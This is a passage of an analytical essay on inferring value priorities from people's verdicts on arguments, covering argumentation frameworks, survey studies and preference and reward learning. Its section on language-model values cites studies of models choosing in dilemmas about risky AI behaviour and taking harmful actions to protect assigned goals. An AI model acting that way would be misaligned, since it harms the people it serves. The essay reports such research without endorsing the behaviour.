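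Their model gives each possible attack a prior probability. For any set of attacks, it finds which of the extensions they allow matches the most of a person's verdicts. If *s* of the *n* verdicts match, the likelihood is (*w*ˢ − 1)/(*w*ⁿ − 1), where the analyst chooses *w* > 1. With a large *w*, mismatches lower the likelihood sharply.

One of their examples has three arguments, *w* = 2 and attacks that always run in both directions. Suppose someone accepts only the first argument. If there are no attacks, the only extension contains all three arguments, so one verdict out of three matches and the likelihood is 1/7. If only the first and second arguments conflict, two verdicts match and the likelihood is 3/7. If all three arguments conflict, every verdict matches and the likelihood is 1. When other people accept only the second argument or only the third, the posterior moves towards all three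 conflicts being present, even though their individual priors were 10%, 15% and 20%.

Ten arguments form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion sets of two-way attacks. Kido and Liao therefore use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one attack at a time while holding the others fixed, and count how often each set comes up.

They first tested the model on artificial data. They generated random frameworks with ten arguments and ten two-way attacks, computed the extensions, added noise to them and tried to recover the attacks. They scored the results with the F-measure, which is high only if the model finds most of the real attacks and few false ones. With stable extensions, the F-measure stayed above 0.8 even at 40% noise. They found the model "totally useless" when attacks could run in only one direction, because many different sets of one-way attacks produce the same extensions.

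That limits the model's use for inferring values. When two arguments attack each other, at least one of the attacks always succeeds, so no audience accepts both. Accepting an argument together with its attacker would be the clearest evidence of a value preference, but the model works only where this never happens.

Kido and Liao took ten arguments about active euthanasia from an online forum and asked only 29 people which ones they accepted. The three sets of attacks that the sampler drew most often shared four conflicts, all of which seem reasonable. One was between the argument that the law should allow euthanasia because doctors should respect a patient's will and the argument that the patient's will is not enough.

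*A Bayesian Approach to Direct and Inverse Abstract Argumentation Problems* (Kido and Liao, 2019), an earlier version of the work, also tested the model on people whose verdicts had been held out, and reported a best accuracy of around 80%. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because, for each set of attacks, the formula scores a person's verdicts against whichever extension matches them best, and one can identify that extension only after seeing the verdicts. The figure therefore measures how close people came to some defensible position, not how well the model predicted which position they would take. *Argument-Based Bayesian Estimation of Attack Graphs* (Kido and Zenker, 2017), a smaller study with five arguments, reports a best accuracy of 0.786 and concludes that such inference is possible in principle.

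An observer can be unsure about attacks and values at once, and the hospital example shows why she should be. Suppose she is 90% sure that *c* attacks *b*. The board may instead think that removing names only partly protects patients, so that *c* is no objection to *b*. Without that attack, the board would accept *b* under every ordering, and all three verdicts fit if privacy ranks first. The average likelihood of the verdicts across the six orderings is 0.273 without the attack and 0.021 with it, a ratio of 13 to 1.

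The probability that the attack is missing therefore rises from 10% to 59%. The probability of T > P > H falls to 29%, and the probability that privacy ranks first rises to 58%. An observer who attributed all the inconsistency to random errors would have favoured an ordering with thrift first.

### Choices and reasons in an energy survey

Asking people for their reasons can reduce the guesswork. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper by the same group that estimated people's value rankings from both their choices and their written reasons. The group relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding, so a value that influenced a choice should appear in the person's explanation.

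The data come from a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân in April and May 2020. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market. They could add a written reason for each option they supported, and 876 gave at least one, for a total of 3,229. Four annotators identified 18 values in the reasons. Liscio and colleagues used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

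There are no attacks in this approach. A table records which values are relevant to which options, and everyone starts with the same table. A value counts as relevant to an option if annotators found it in at least 20 of the reasons that participants gave for that option. Liscio and colleagues compare five rules for turning this table, the points and the reasons into a ranking, which may contain ties:

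| Rule | How it ranks the values |
|---|---|
| Choices only | by the points given to the options for which each value is relevant |
| Reasons only | by how often the participant mentions each value |
| Tie-breaking | starts from an existing ranking and puts a mentioned value above an unmentioned one if they tie |
| Reasons before choices | if an unmentioned value ranks above one mentioned for an option, removes the unmentioned value's link to that option, then ranks by points again |
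| Reasons across options | if the reasons for two options imply opposite preferences, links each value only to the option it was mentioned for, then ranks by points again |

They also test a combination that applies the last rule, then the fourth, then tie-breaking.

In the paper's example, a participant gives the options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options and scores 100. Cooperation scores 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. Suppose she explains her 30 points for the market option by mentioning only leadership. The fourth rule then removes that option's links to cost-effectiveness and cooperation, because both ranked above leadership. Cost-effectiveness drops to 70, level with nature. Cooperation drops to 50, which moves it from second place to fourth even though she wrote nothing about it.

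Treating silence this way is a strong assumption, since people don't usually list every consideration. The printed algorithm for this rule goes further than the paper's description, because it removes the link of any value that ranks above a mentioned value, even if the participant mentioned both for the same option.

The choices-only rule has a different weakness. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it gets all 100 points from every participant and always ranks first, alone or in a tie. As with *d* in the hospital's dispute, the choices provide no information about it. On average, the reasons-only rule ranks leadership first, while the choices-only rule ranks it last.

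### How well the estimates match human judgment

To evaluate the rules, Liscio and colleagues asked two people who knew the consultation to read participants' choices and reasons and judge which of two values each participant ranked higher. The evaluators could also answer that the values were equal or that they did not know. They made 1,047 comparisons, and removing the "don't know" answers left 766.

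The two evaluators read each person's own explanation before judging how that person ranked two values. Both judged the same comparison in 269 cases and agreed in 122 of them (45%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247. These may have been unusually hard cases, since the study used only pairs of values on which the rules disagreed.

Where the evaluators agreed, the combined rule matched them 2.64 times as often as the choices-only rule did. The reasons-only rule did almost as well as the combined one, so most of the improvement came from the reasons.

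This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the evaluators also read the written reasons and may have given them more weight than the points, as the successful rules do. Neither the evaluators nor the rules had access to the participants' real priorities. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the participants themselves would be the most effective check.

They propose doing this in future consultations, beginning with the people whose choices and reasons conflict most. The system would estimate one ranking from a participant's choices and another from her reasons, then measure the distance between them. A pair of values in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, and a pair that is tied in only one ranking adds 1, so five values give a maximum of 20. The system would then ask the participants whose two rankings were furthest apart whether it had interpreted their reasons correctly,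 and use the answers to retrain the program that finds values in texts.

The study only simulated these conversations, using labels that annotators had already given to the selected participants' texts. Choosing participants by conflict worked no better than choosing them at random, possibly because it tended to select people who had written very little. Their reasons-only rankings consist mostly of ties, which differ from almost any choices-only ranking, so a large distance often meant missing information rather than a real conflict. Also, the average distance was already 8, so large distances did not single out unusual participants.

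### Labelling arguments with values

The energy study also measured how much mislabelled texts can distort a ranking. Its classifier, a Dutch language model trained on the annotated reasons, reached an F-measure (F1) of 0.64. If it missed values as often as it added false ones, 36% of its labels were wrong and it missed 36% of the correct ones. When Liscio and colleagues replaced the annotators' labels with the classifier's, the estimated rankings moved by an average distance of 1.88, roughly equivalent to reversing one pair of values out of ten. The standard deviation was 2.88, so some participants' rankings changed much more.

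Labelling arguments from many sources is harder. The main public test is ValueEval, a competition held in 2023. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition's 9,324 arguments, which come from six sources, including religious texts, political discussions and newspaper editorials. Three crowdworkers checked each argument for 54 values, which the competition grouped into 20 categories.

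An argument can belong to several categories. *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) contrasts an argument against whaling that appeals to nature with a reply that appeals to tradition. The paper's system, which won on the main test set, averages the predictions of several language models. *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) describes another entry, which combined three models and scored 0.48, against 0.42 for the baseline. If false and missing labels are equally common, a score of 0.48 means that about half of the labels the system assigns are wrong.

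These scores are from 2023, and newer, much stronger language models may do better. But an inference about values usually needs several correct labels. Even if each label had an 80% chance of being right, a labeller would get all four of the hospital's arguments right only 41% of the time. A wrong label, unlike a wrong verdict, also affects every comparison involving that argument. An observer who uses automatic labels should therefore not only report the F1 score but also label a sample by hand and check how much the inferred ordering changes, as the energy study did.

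### Value priorities of language models

Researchers can put thousands of dilemmas to a language model, far more than any committee would answer. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranks 16 values for each model from its choices in AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of dilemmas about risky AI behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how elicitation methods affect such results, describes the procedure. Each of the 3,000 dilemmas offers two actions, each with a list of values that support it. A choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, turn these wins and losses into a ranking.

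The procedure works even when choices are inconsistent, because one unexpected result shifts the ratings only a little. Researchers can also compare the ratings with a model's stated values, which they collect by asking it directly which of two values is more important, using five different wordings.

The two rankings were only weakly correlated. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now several generations old. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices. With only 16 values, correlations of this size are common between unrelated rankings, so the negative figures don't show that the models' choices were opposed to their statements.

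*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) finds a similar gap in ten models. It compares their answers to a standard human questionnaire, which describes people who hold various values, with their answers to questions where ten values conflict. When values conflicted, the models gave less priority to abstract, outward-looking concerns and more to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close by. A ranking from the questionnaire would therefore poorly predict how these models resolve conflicts.

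Rankings based on choices have a problem of their own, because most dilemmas set several values against several others. One dilemma in DailyDilemmas, a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas covering 301 values, is whether Emma should disclose her health status. According to *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), disclosure reflects honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, while silence reflects self, independence and privacy. A model that chooses disclosure implicitly prefers the first set to the second.

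Under the rule that Bench-Capon and Sartor take from Prakken, this choice requires only that the highest-ranked of the nine values belongs to the first set. The other five values in that set could all rank below privacy, so the choice doesn't justify counting a win for each of them. Counting those wins anyway can give a value a high rating just because it often appears alongside one that the model favours.

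Averages can also hide contradictions. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) applies a simpler measure to models' answers to dilemmas from Reddit. For each pair of its four values, it divides the number of times the model prefers one value by the number of dilemmas in which both occur, and combines these rates into an overall score for each value. Suppose a model preferred health to privacy, privacy to thrift, and thrift to health, each 60% of the time. All three values would score 50%, as if the model had no preferences. An observer should therefore check the separate pairs before trusting the overall ranking. The study also calculates the rates separately for each Reddit community, which can show whether a model's priorities depend on the kind of dilemma.

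How well a ranking survives rewording depends on how demanding the test is. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) asks language models which of two losses or harms is worse, using five wordings and both option orders. It covers 91 comparisons between goals and 231 between harms. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each item a score and makes the probability of preferring one item to another depend on the gap between their scores. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scored item, and a gap of 2.2 to a 90% chance. Inconsistent answers are therefore more likely between items with close scores, whereas a fixed error rate would make them equally likely for every pair.

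The rankings hardly changed when any one wording was left out or the order of the options was reversed (correlations were at least 0.96). This is good evidence that no single wording produced the result. But a ranking based on four of the five wordings shares most of its data with the full ranking, so the two were bound to be similar. A harder test would compare rankings that each use a different wording.

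*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* also reports that rankings based on choices were more consistent than rankings based on direct questions. It measured consistency across five common contexts for the choice-based rankings but across five wordings for the question-based ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewording.

None of these correlations measures whether a ranking predicts new choices. As with court decisions, one could test this by computing ratings from half the dilemmas and using them to predict the choices in the other half. But if honesty and courage nearly always support the same action, even good predictions would not show which ranks higher.

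## Whether the ordering exists before the debate

Using past verdicts to predict new ones assumes that the audience ranks its values the same way in each debate. But if a hospital board worked out how to rank health and privacy while it argued about patient records, it had no ranking of them before the meeting, and it may rank them differently next time.

### Searle and Perelman on ranking values

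Searle argued in *Rationality in Action* (2001) that ordered preferences are typically a product of practical reasoning (the chapter also appeared in Spanish as *¿Por qué no hay ninguna lógica deductiva de la razón práctica?*, 2011). His example is a man who wants to go to Paris and believes that flying is the best way to get there, which gives him a reason to want to fly. But flying causes him nausea and terror, which he wants to avoid, so he also has a reason to want not to fly. His original desires are consistent, but together with his beliefs they lead to contradictory desires about flying.

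Searle says a rational person need not have ranked combinations of her desires before she deliberates. He accepts that the man prefers an unpleasant flight to Paris over a comfortable stay at home, but he thinks this description wrongly implies that the preference came before the reasoning. Weighing the trip against the nausea is the hard part of the decision, and a theory that starts from a finished ranking leaves it out.

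Tuomela (2002), in a review also titled *Rationality in Action*, objected that the theory Searle attacks "smacks of a straw man" and that some of Searle's criticisms about preferences are mistaken, though for lack of space he did not explain which ones. Searle could still be right about when people form their preferences, even if nobody holds the whole theory he rejects.

Searle's claim is also weaker than the one Bench-Capon and colleagues draw from it. He says "typically", whereas they say in their abstract that no agent can rank its aspirations outside a particular context, and that a ranking therefore cannot be an input to practical reasoning. That seems too strong, because a hospital can adopt a written policy that confidentiality comes before cost, and its board can then apply the policy to a dispute nobody had anticipated.

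Perelman, whose work on audiences influenced value-based argumentation, allows for both kinds of ranking. According to ICAR's *Values 1*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, he looked for a logic of value judgments and concluded that there was none. Two contradictory factual claims cannot both be true, so people can drop a false one, but they can only rank values that conflict.

However, people can argue about the ranking using general principles that Perelman calls loci. The locus of quantity is that more of a good thing is better, and the locus of quality is that rarer things are worth more. A board member might put health above privacy because research helps thousands of patients. Another might answer that the hospital should protect trust first because few people can be trusted with a secret.

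*The New Rhetoric*, which Perelman wrote with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca (1958), places hierarchies among the starting points of argument, along with facts and values. A speaker can therefore rely on a ranking that the audience already accepts. But ICAR notes that people can withdraw their acceptance, and *The New Rhetoric* does not treat any audience as fixed. On this view, an audience can hold an ordering before a debate and abandon it by the end.

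### How an ordering emerges from a dialogue

The dialogue that Bench-Capon and colleagues use to build positions starts with the arguments a person wants to accept and ends with their preferences. In an abstract example with five values, the proponent wants to accept eight arguments and starts with no preferences, so all 120 orderings are possible. Each time he answers an objection with a preference, fewer orderings remain: 60, then 40, 15, 10 and finally three.

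Some of these preferences depend on how he chose to answer, just as a proponent in the hospital's dispute could defend *a* by ranking either privacy above thrift or health above privacy. Someone else who wanted the same eight arguments might therefore end up with a different ordering. Once the proponent states a preference, he must keep to it for the rest of the dialogue.

Bench-Capon and colleagues describe the resulting preferences in three ways. In the introduction, they say that the preferences emerge during the debate. Later they say that the debate reveals the preferences, as if the proponent had them all along. They add that in law, the technique shows how past cases implicitly resolved conflicts between values. The mathematics is the same for all three, so an observer cannot tell from the formalism alone which of these she has inferred.

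### Disposition, commitment or summary

An inferred ordering could be a standing disposition, a ranking of values that the audience already had and that helped cause its verdicts. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* treats preferences in economics similarly, as subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats preferences as subjective evaluations that compare one thing with another, but someone can make such an evaluation on the spot and forget it afterwards.

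The ordering could instead be a commitment the audience took on during the debate. The audience would then have a reason to stick to the ordering whether or not it matches anything they thought before, much as people have a reason to keep a promise.

The ordering could instead be only a summary of what the audience has accepted. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* warns against confusing preferences with selections. A selection happens at a particular time, but the preference it is supposed to express is not tied to that time.

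These readings lead to different expectations about the next debate. Suppose the board accepted {*a*, *b*, *d*} in the records dispute. This requires it to rank both health and thrift above privacy, but does not require it to rank health against thrift. The board then considers the proposals for cameras in the wards and for a cancer scanner.

| Reading of the ordering | Cameras (health against privacy) | Scanner (health against thrift) |
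|---|---|---|
| Standing disposition | the board puts health first again | the board already has a preference, which the observer doesn't know |
| Commitment | the board puts health first if it considers itself bound by its earlier decision | the board has no preference until it discusses the scanner |
| Summary of verdicts | no prediction | no prediction |

The scanner case separates the first two readings better than the camera case does. If the board already has a preference between health and thrift, the outcome should not depend on which member speaks first or which objection comes up early. If the board forms the preference while it discusses the scanner, either could decide the outcome.

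Both readings can predict the same verdict on the cameras, for different reasons. A disposition should still affect the verdict if the members have forgotten the records dispute. A commitment should have more effect if someone reads out the old minutes, and less if most of the members have been replaced. The board might also withdraw the commitment openly by saying that it was wrong about privacy.

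An observer who treats the ordering as a summary of past verdicts can predict new ones only by assuming that the pattern will continue. That assumption needs separate evidence, because even a perfect fit to past verdicts does not support it.

### Arguing about the ordering itself

A debate can also be about how to rank the values. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, represent this by letting arguments attack attacks. In their introductory example, two people discuss the weather. One says it will be dry because the BBC forecast sunshine, and the other says it will be wet because CNN forecast rain. The first adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, which is an argument against letting CNN's forecast defeat the BBC's. The second replies that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison than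 instinct, so the forecast of rain wins.

For values, they arrange the arguments in three levels:

- The lowest level contains the ordinary arguments about what to do.
- The middle level contains statements of preference, such as "health outranks privacy". This statement attacks every attack by a privacy argument on a health argument. The statement that privacy outranks health attacks it, and it attacks that statement in return.
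- The top level contains arguments that stand for whole audiences. Each one settles the conflicts in the middle level according to one complete ordering.

People can add other arguments to the middle level. For example, a member's statement that the hospital has promised patients to put confidentiality first attacks the claim that health outranks privacy. People can also add a fourth level to argue about which audience to prefer.

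Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that one can translate these frameworks into Dung's original kind without changing which ordinary arguments are acceptable. The translation inserts a new argument, "*x* defeats *y*", between *x* and *y*, which a statement of preference can attack directly. Preferences then become arguments like any others, so people can put them forward, attack them and withdraw them.

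In one of their dialogues, a speaker withdraws a preference and wins because of it. There are three arguments: *x* promotes life, while *y* and *z* promote property. Argument *y* attacks *x*, *z* attacks *y*, and *x* attacks *z*. Every ordering of the two values accepts *x*. The proponent defends *x* as follows:

1. The opponent objects that *y* defeats *x*.
2. The proponent claims that life outranks property, so *y*'s attack fails. The opponent claims that property outranks life.
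3. The proponent withdraws his claim and argues that *z* defeats *y*.
4. The opponent could answer this only if *x* defeated *z*. But *x* promotes life and *z* promotes property, and the opponent has just ranked property higher. The proponent wins.

Modgil and Bench-Capon recommend this as a tactic because it leads the opponent to commit to a preference that the proponent can then use. They also criticise the earlier dialogue by Bench-Capon and colleagues for making a proponent commit to a preference even when his argument is acceptable under every ordering.

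An observer could easily misread such a debate. If she stopped listening after the proponent's claim about life, she would attribute to him a preference that he stated for tactical reasons and later dropped. The opponent finishes with a stated preference for property over life, but he adopted it to answer that claim. She could learn nothing about either debater's preferences from the final verdict on *x*, because *x* is acceptable under every ordering.

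If the proponent defends *y* instead, he has to commit to ranking life above property, because *y* is accepted only under that ordering. The opponent need not share this preference. It is a condition of the proponent's position, so an observer should not attribute it to everyone in the debate.

### Verdicts from before and after a change

If the audience changes its ordering during a discussion, combining all its verdicts can produce an ordering that it never held. Suppose the board begins with P > T > H, ranking privacy first, thrift second and health last. It accepts *a*, the argument for sharing the records, because it expects to remove the names. Then a member points out that the hospital is running a deficit and persuades the others to rank thrift above privacy, so the ordering becomes T > P > H.

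Under the new ordering, the board accepts that removing the names costs too much (*d*). It therefore rejects *c*, the proposal to remove them, and accepts *b*, the objection that sharing the records would expose confidences. It should now also reject *a*, but nobody reopens that vote.

The minutes therefore list *a*, *b* and *d* as accepted and *c* as rejected. These verdicts imply H > P, yet the board ranked health last throughout. The verdicts are consistent with one another, so the methods for inconsistent verdicts would not help here.

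The observer can avoid false conclusions, though she will learn less, by recording when the board gave each verdict and separately fitting the verdicts from before and after the argument about the deficit. Before that argument she has only the acceptance of *a*, which forces no preference, and after it she has the rejection of *c*, which correctly forces T > P. The members' agreement to rank thrift above privacy is also evidence, and more direct than a verdict on *c*.

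A change in verdicts can also come from a change in circumstances. *Argumentation with justified preferences* describes a sequence of frameworks, each justifying the preferences used in the next. A rule for ranking arguments can have a "guard", a piece of information that an earlier framework must establish before the rule applies. The board's rule might be that thrift outranks privacy, with the deficit as its guard. If the deficit disappears, the board can return to its old ordering without having changed its mind. An observer who expects the ordering to carry over to the next debate therefore needs to know the board's reasons for it.

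### Accepting an argument for its conclusion

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person works it out in response to a question instead of recalling it. In a standard demonstration, known as preference reversal, many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second when asked what each is worth. An observer would infer opposite preferences from the choices and the prices.

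People's judgments of arguments can also depend on the conclusion. In experiments on belief bias, participants who are asked whether a conclusion follows from its premises accept more invalid arguments when they find the conclusion believable. Neither kind of experiment tests how people rank values such as health and privacy, and believing a conclusion is different from wanting it to be true. The experiments give reason to check whether similar effects occur in debates about values, but they do not show how large those effects would be.

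Bench-Capon and colleagues similarly assume in their theory that people come to a debate inclined towards some actions and reluctant to take others, and that they tend to favour arguments that match these inclinations. Their evidence is the example of a politician who avoids arguments for raising taxes. Anyone inferring his values from his programme might conclude that he ranks enterprise above equality, when he avoided those arguments because of the election.

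This would mislead an observer even if the audience had a stable ordering. Suppose the board always ranks privacy above health, but its members like research and want to approve it. In one year they consider ten research projects, each supported by an argument from health and opposed by an unattacked argument from privacy. The board's ordering requires it to reject all ten health arguments, but it accepts eight because its members like the projects.

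An observer who considers both rankings equally likely and assumes independent errors at a rate of 10% would put the odds at 531,441 to 1 in favour of the board ranking health above privacy. More verdicts of the same kind would only make her more confident in this wrong ordering, because the errors all point the same way, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

She can detect the problem by comparing arguments that appeal to the same value but support opposite conclusions. Some arguments from health count against research, for example that patients who fear exposure will stay away from their doctors. If the board accepts arguments from health when they favour a project and rejects them when they oppose one, even though the competing value is the same each time, then the conclusion of each argument explains the board's verdicts better than the value it appeals to.

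Whether the board has made a mistake depends on whether its value ordering is a standing disposition or a commitment. If it is a disposition, the board's acceptance of the eight arguments misrepresents it. If it is a commitment, the board may have started from conclusions it liked, accepted that these required ranking health above privacy, and become bound by that ranking. It would then be fair to ask its members to respect the ranking when it leads to a conclusion they dislike.

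### Testing whether an ordering carries over

The test suggested for court decisions, inferring an ordering from some verdicts and predicting others, can also show how stable the ordering is. Researchers could design an experiment for this as follows:

1. Write several small disputes for every pair of values, on different subjects, each made up of an unattacked argument and a second argument that it attacks.
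2. Let each value support popular conclusions in some disputes and unpopular ones in others.
3. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the study to label the arguments with values. Check that the participants agree on the facts and on which arguments attack which.
4. Divide the disputes at random into two sets. Infer each participant's ordering from her verdicts on the first set.
5. Write down the predictions for the second set before she judges it, and predict only where all the fitting orderings agree.

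The number of correct predictions means little without a baseline. If nearly everyone ranks life above property, one person's ordering will predict another person's verdicts well. The test should therefore be whether an ordering inferred from a participant's own earlier verdicts predicts her later ones better than an ordering inferred from other people's verdicts.

With three values, a random ordering has a one-in-six chance of matching all of a consistent participant's preferences, however many disputes the test contains. With five values, the chance is one in 120.

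The researchers should also decide in advance how long they expect the ordering to last. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* gives the example of Cyril, who prefers F to G, later G to H, and later still H to F. He may be inconsistent or, more charitably, he may have changed his mind. If the researchers don't set a period in advance, they can treat every failed prediction as a change of mind, and then no verdict can be evidence against a stable ordering.

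Accurate predictions would show that the ordering lasted from the first set to the second, but not that it existed before the first set, because participants might have formed it then and remembered it. To test this, the researchers could randomly assign each participant to one of two opening debates. In one, the arguments for a popular policy promote health and the objections promote privacy. In the other, the values are swapped. Both groups then judge the same new disputes.

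Random assignment makes it unlikely that two large groups differed much in their values beforehand. If participants arrived with their orderings and the opening debate did not change them, both groups should judge the new disputes similarly. If the group whose popular policy promoted health favours health more often than the other group does, the opening debate helped to shape the ordering. The new disputes could be repeated a month later, with only half of each group reminded of what they had accepted. This would show whether the difference lasts by itself or depends on holding people to what they accepted.

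## Comparison with preference learning and reward learning in AI

AI researchers also try to infer what people want from what they do. In preference learning, they infer how a person ranks options from her choices between them. In reward learning, they infer a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations or actions, and then train a program to act so that its total reward is high. Several rankings or reward functions often fit the same evidence, and some results about this ambiguity have close counterparts for inference from arguments.

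### Four inverse problems

| Problem | What the observer sees | What she infers | What she assumes about the chooser | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a ranking from pairwise choices | which of two options a person picks | a ranking of the options | the person picks the higher-ranked option, perhaps with some errors | pairs that no chain of choices connects, and how much better one option is |
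| Fitting a reward model to comparisons | which of two options or courses of action a person prefers | a number for each option | the better option is more likely to win, with a probability that depends on the gap | at least a constant added to every number |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | behaviour in a known environment | a reward function | the person acts optimally, or errs in a known way | every other reward that leads to the same behaviour |
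| Inverse problem for arguments | verdicts on arguments | an ordering of values | the audience applies the defeat rule to the given attacks and labels | pairs of values that can swap places without changing a verdict |

The first and last problems are the same in disputes with only two arguments, where the verdict on the attacked argument amounts to a choice between two values. Larger disputes also produce either-or conditions, which a list of pairwise choices can't express.

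Choices between policies are less direct evidence about values. Suppose the hospital board chooses between three policies for its patient records, and an analyst scores each policy by the values it respects:

| Policy | Health | Privacy | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the records with names | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the names and share | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the board picks anonymised sharing over both alternatives, preference learning ranks that policy first. The analyst can't predict from this ranking alone what the board would decide about cameras in the wards. But the analyst can give each value a weight and assume the board picks the policy with the highest total weight. Anonymised sharing gives up only thrift, so it has the highest total when thrift has the lowest weight. The analyst therefore infers that both health and privacy outrank thrift.

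An observer of the arguments infers less, because the accepted set that leads to anonymised sharing, {*a*, *c*, *d*}, forces only P > T. The two methods give different results for the ordering P > T > H. A board that adds up weights in that order shares nothing, because sharing nothing respects its two most important values. A board that judges the four arguments with the same ordering pays to remove the names and shares the records, even though it values thrift above health.

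The second result follows from the dispute, although it looks odd. No argument about thrift attacks one about health, because nobody has said that the research isn't worth the cost. A method that scores policies compares every value in the table, whether or not anyone has raised a conflict between them. Its stronger conclusion is right only if the scores are right and the board considered all of them.

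### Comparisons and the strength of a preference

Researchers usually fit reward models to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. If *r*(*x*) is the reward of option *x*, and exp is the exponential function, then

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = exp(*r*(*x*)) / (exp(*r*(*x*)) + exp(*r*(*y*))).

When the options are trajectories (sequences of actions), *r* is the sum of the rewards along each one. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) calls this the typical assumption about the people making the comparisons. Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

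The better option wins more often when the gap between the two rewards is larger, so we can infer the size of the gap from repeated comparisons. A constant added to both rewards is undetectable, because rewards of 3 and 2 give the better option the same probability of winning as rewards of 2 and 1.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the surprising result that comparisons with errors of this kind leave fewer reward functions possible than comparisons without errors. If a board errs more often when two options are close, its errors reveal how close they are. A board that never errs doesn't reveal this, because it picks its favourite every time, however slight the preference.

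The result requires unlimited data, so that the observer sees each comparison many times. It also depends on the exact form of the errors, as Skalse and colleagues point out. The observer can infer how strong a preference is only because she assumes that its strength affects how often people err. If the error rate were fixed, as in the earlier calculation for the board's minutes, she could not learn this from any number of verdicts.

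### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes, and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which an observed policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) is optimal.

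One of these functions gives zero reward for everything. All actions are then equally good, so whatever the driver does is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the zero reward is therefore always a possible solution, and that Ng and Russell responded by turning the task into an optimisation problem. They favoured rewards under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives. Like the default rules for filling in a value ordering, this criterion selects one answer when the evidence allows several.

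A zero reward explains any route a driver takes. Its nearest counterpart, an audience that ranks all values equally, explains much less because it has to let every attack succeed. In the hospital's dispute, such an audience can accept only {*b*, *d*}.

Even after one excludes the zero reward, many reward functions still fit the data. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward function each kind of data would fail to reveal, even in unlimited amounts.

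The first is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(*s*) to every situation *s* and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. This is like paying a driver a bonus for entering a motorway and taking it back when she leaves. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting situation. The agent's actions can't change where it starts, so its best course of action stays the same.

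The second change redistributes reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. Rewards of 0 and 10 have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, so an agent that maximises its average reward behaves the same way under both.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data would not reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
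| Behaviour with Boltzmann errors, where better actions are exponentially more likely | potential shaping and redistribution between results |
| Comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, with Bradley–Terry errors | changes to the rewards for impossible moves |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry errors | potential shaping with equal Φ at every starting point, and changes to moves that the agent can never reach |
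| Comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, without errors | changes to impossible moves and multiplication by a positive number; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

The second, third and fourth rows assume that the observer knows how error-prone the person is. If she doesn't, she can't distinguish large rewards with frequent errors from small rewards with rare errors.

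This ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards give the same result when used. For example, a very large set of rewards is consistent with optimal behaviour, but any of them can be used to find an optimal policy in the same environment.

The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. Suppose the action with two possible results now leads to the first 90% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 10 then average 1, while rewards of 5 and 5 still average 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can give any average reward to actions whose results have new probabilities. The proof uses reward functions that depend on both the action and its result.

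Inferences from arguments do better here. A forced preference still holds in a new dispute as long as the audience keeps its ordering and the labels are right, though part of the ordering may remain open. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each excludes rewards that the other leaves possible. Adding the scanner dispute to the records dispute narrows the possible orderings in the same way.

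### Separating goals from errors

These results all assume that the observer knows how people turn their goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which includes her biases and turns her goals into behaviour. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both.

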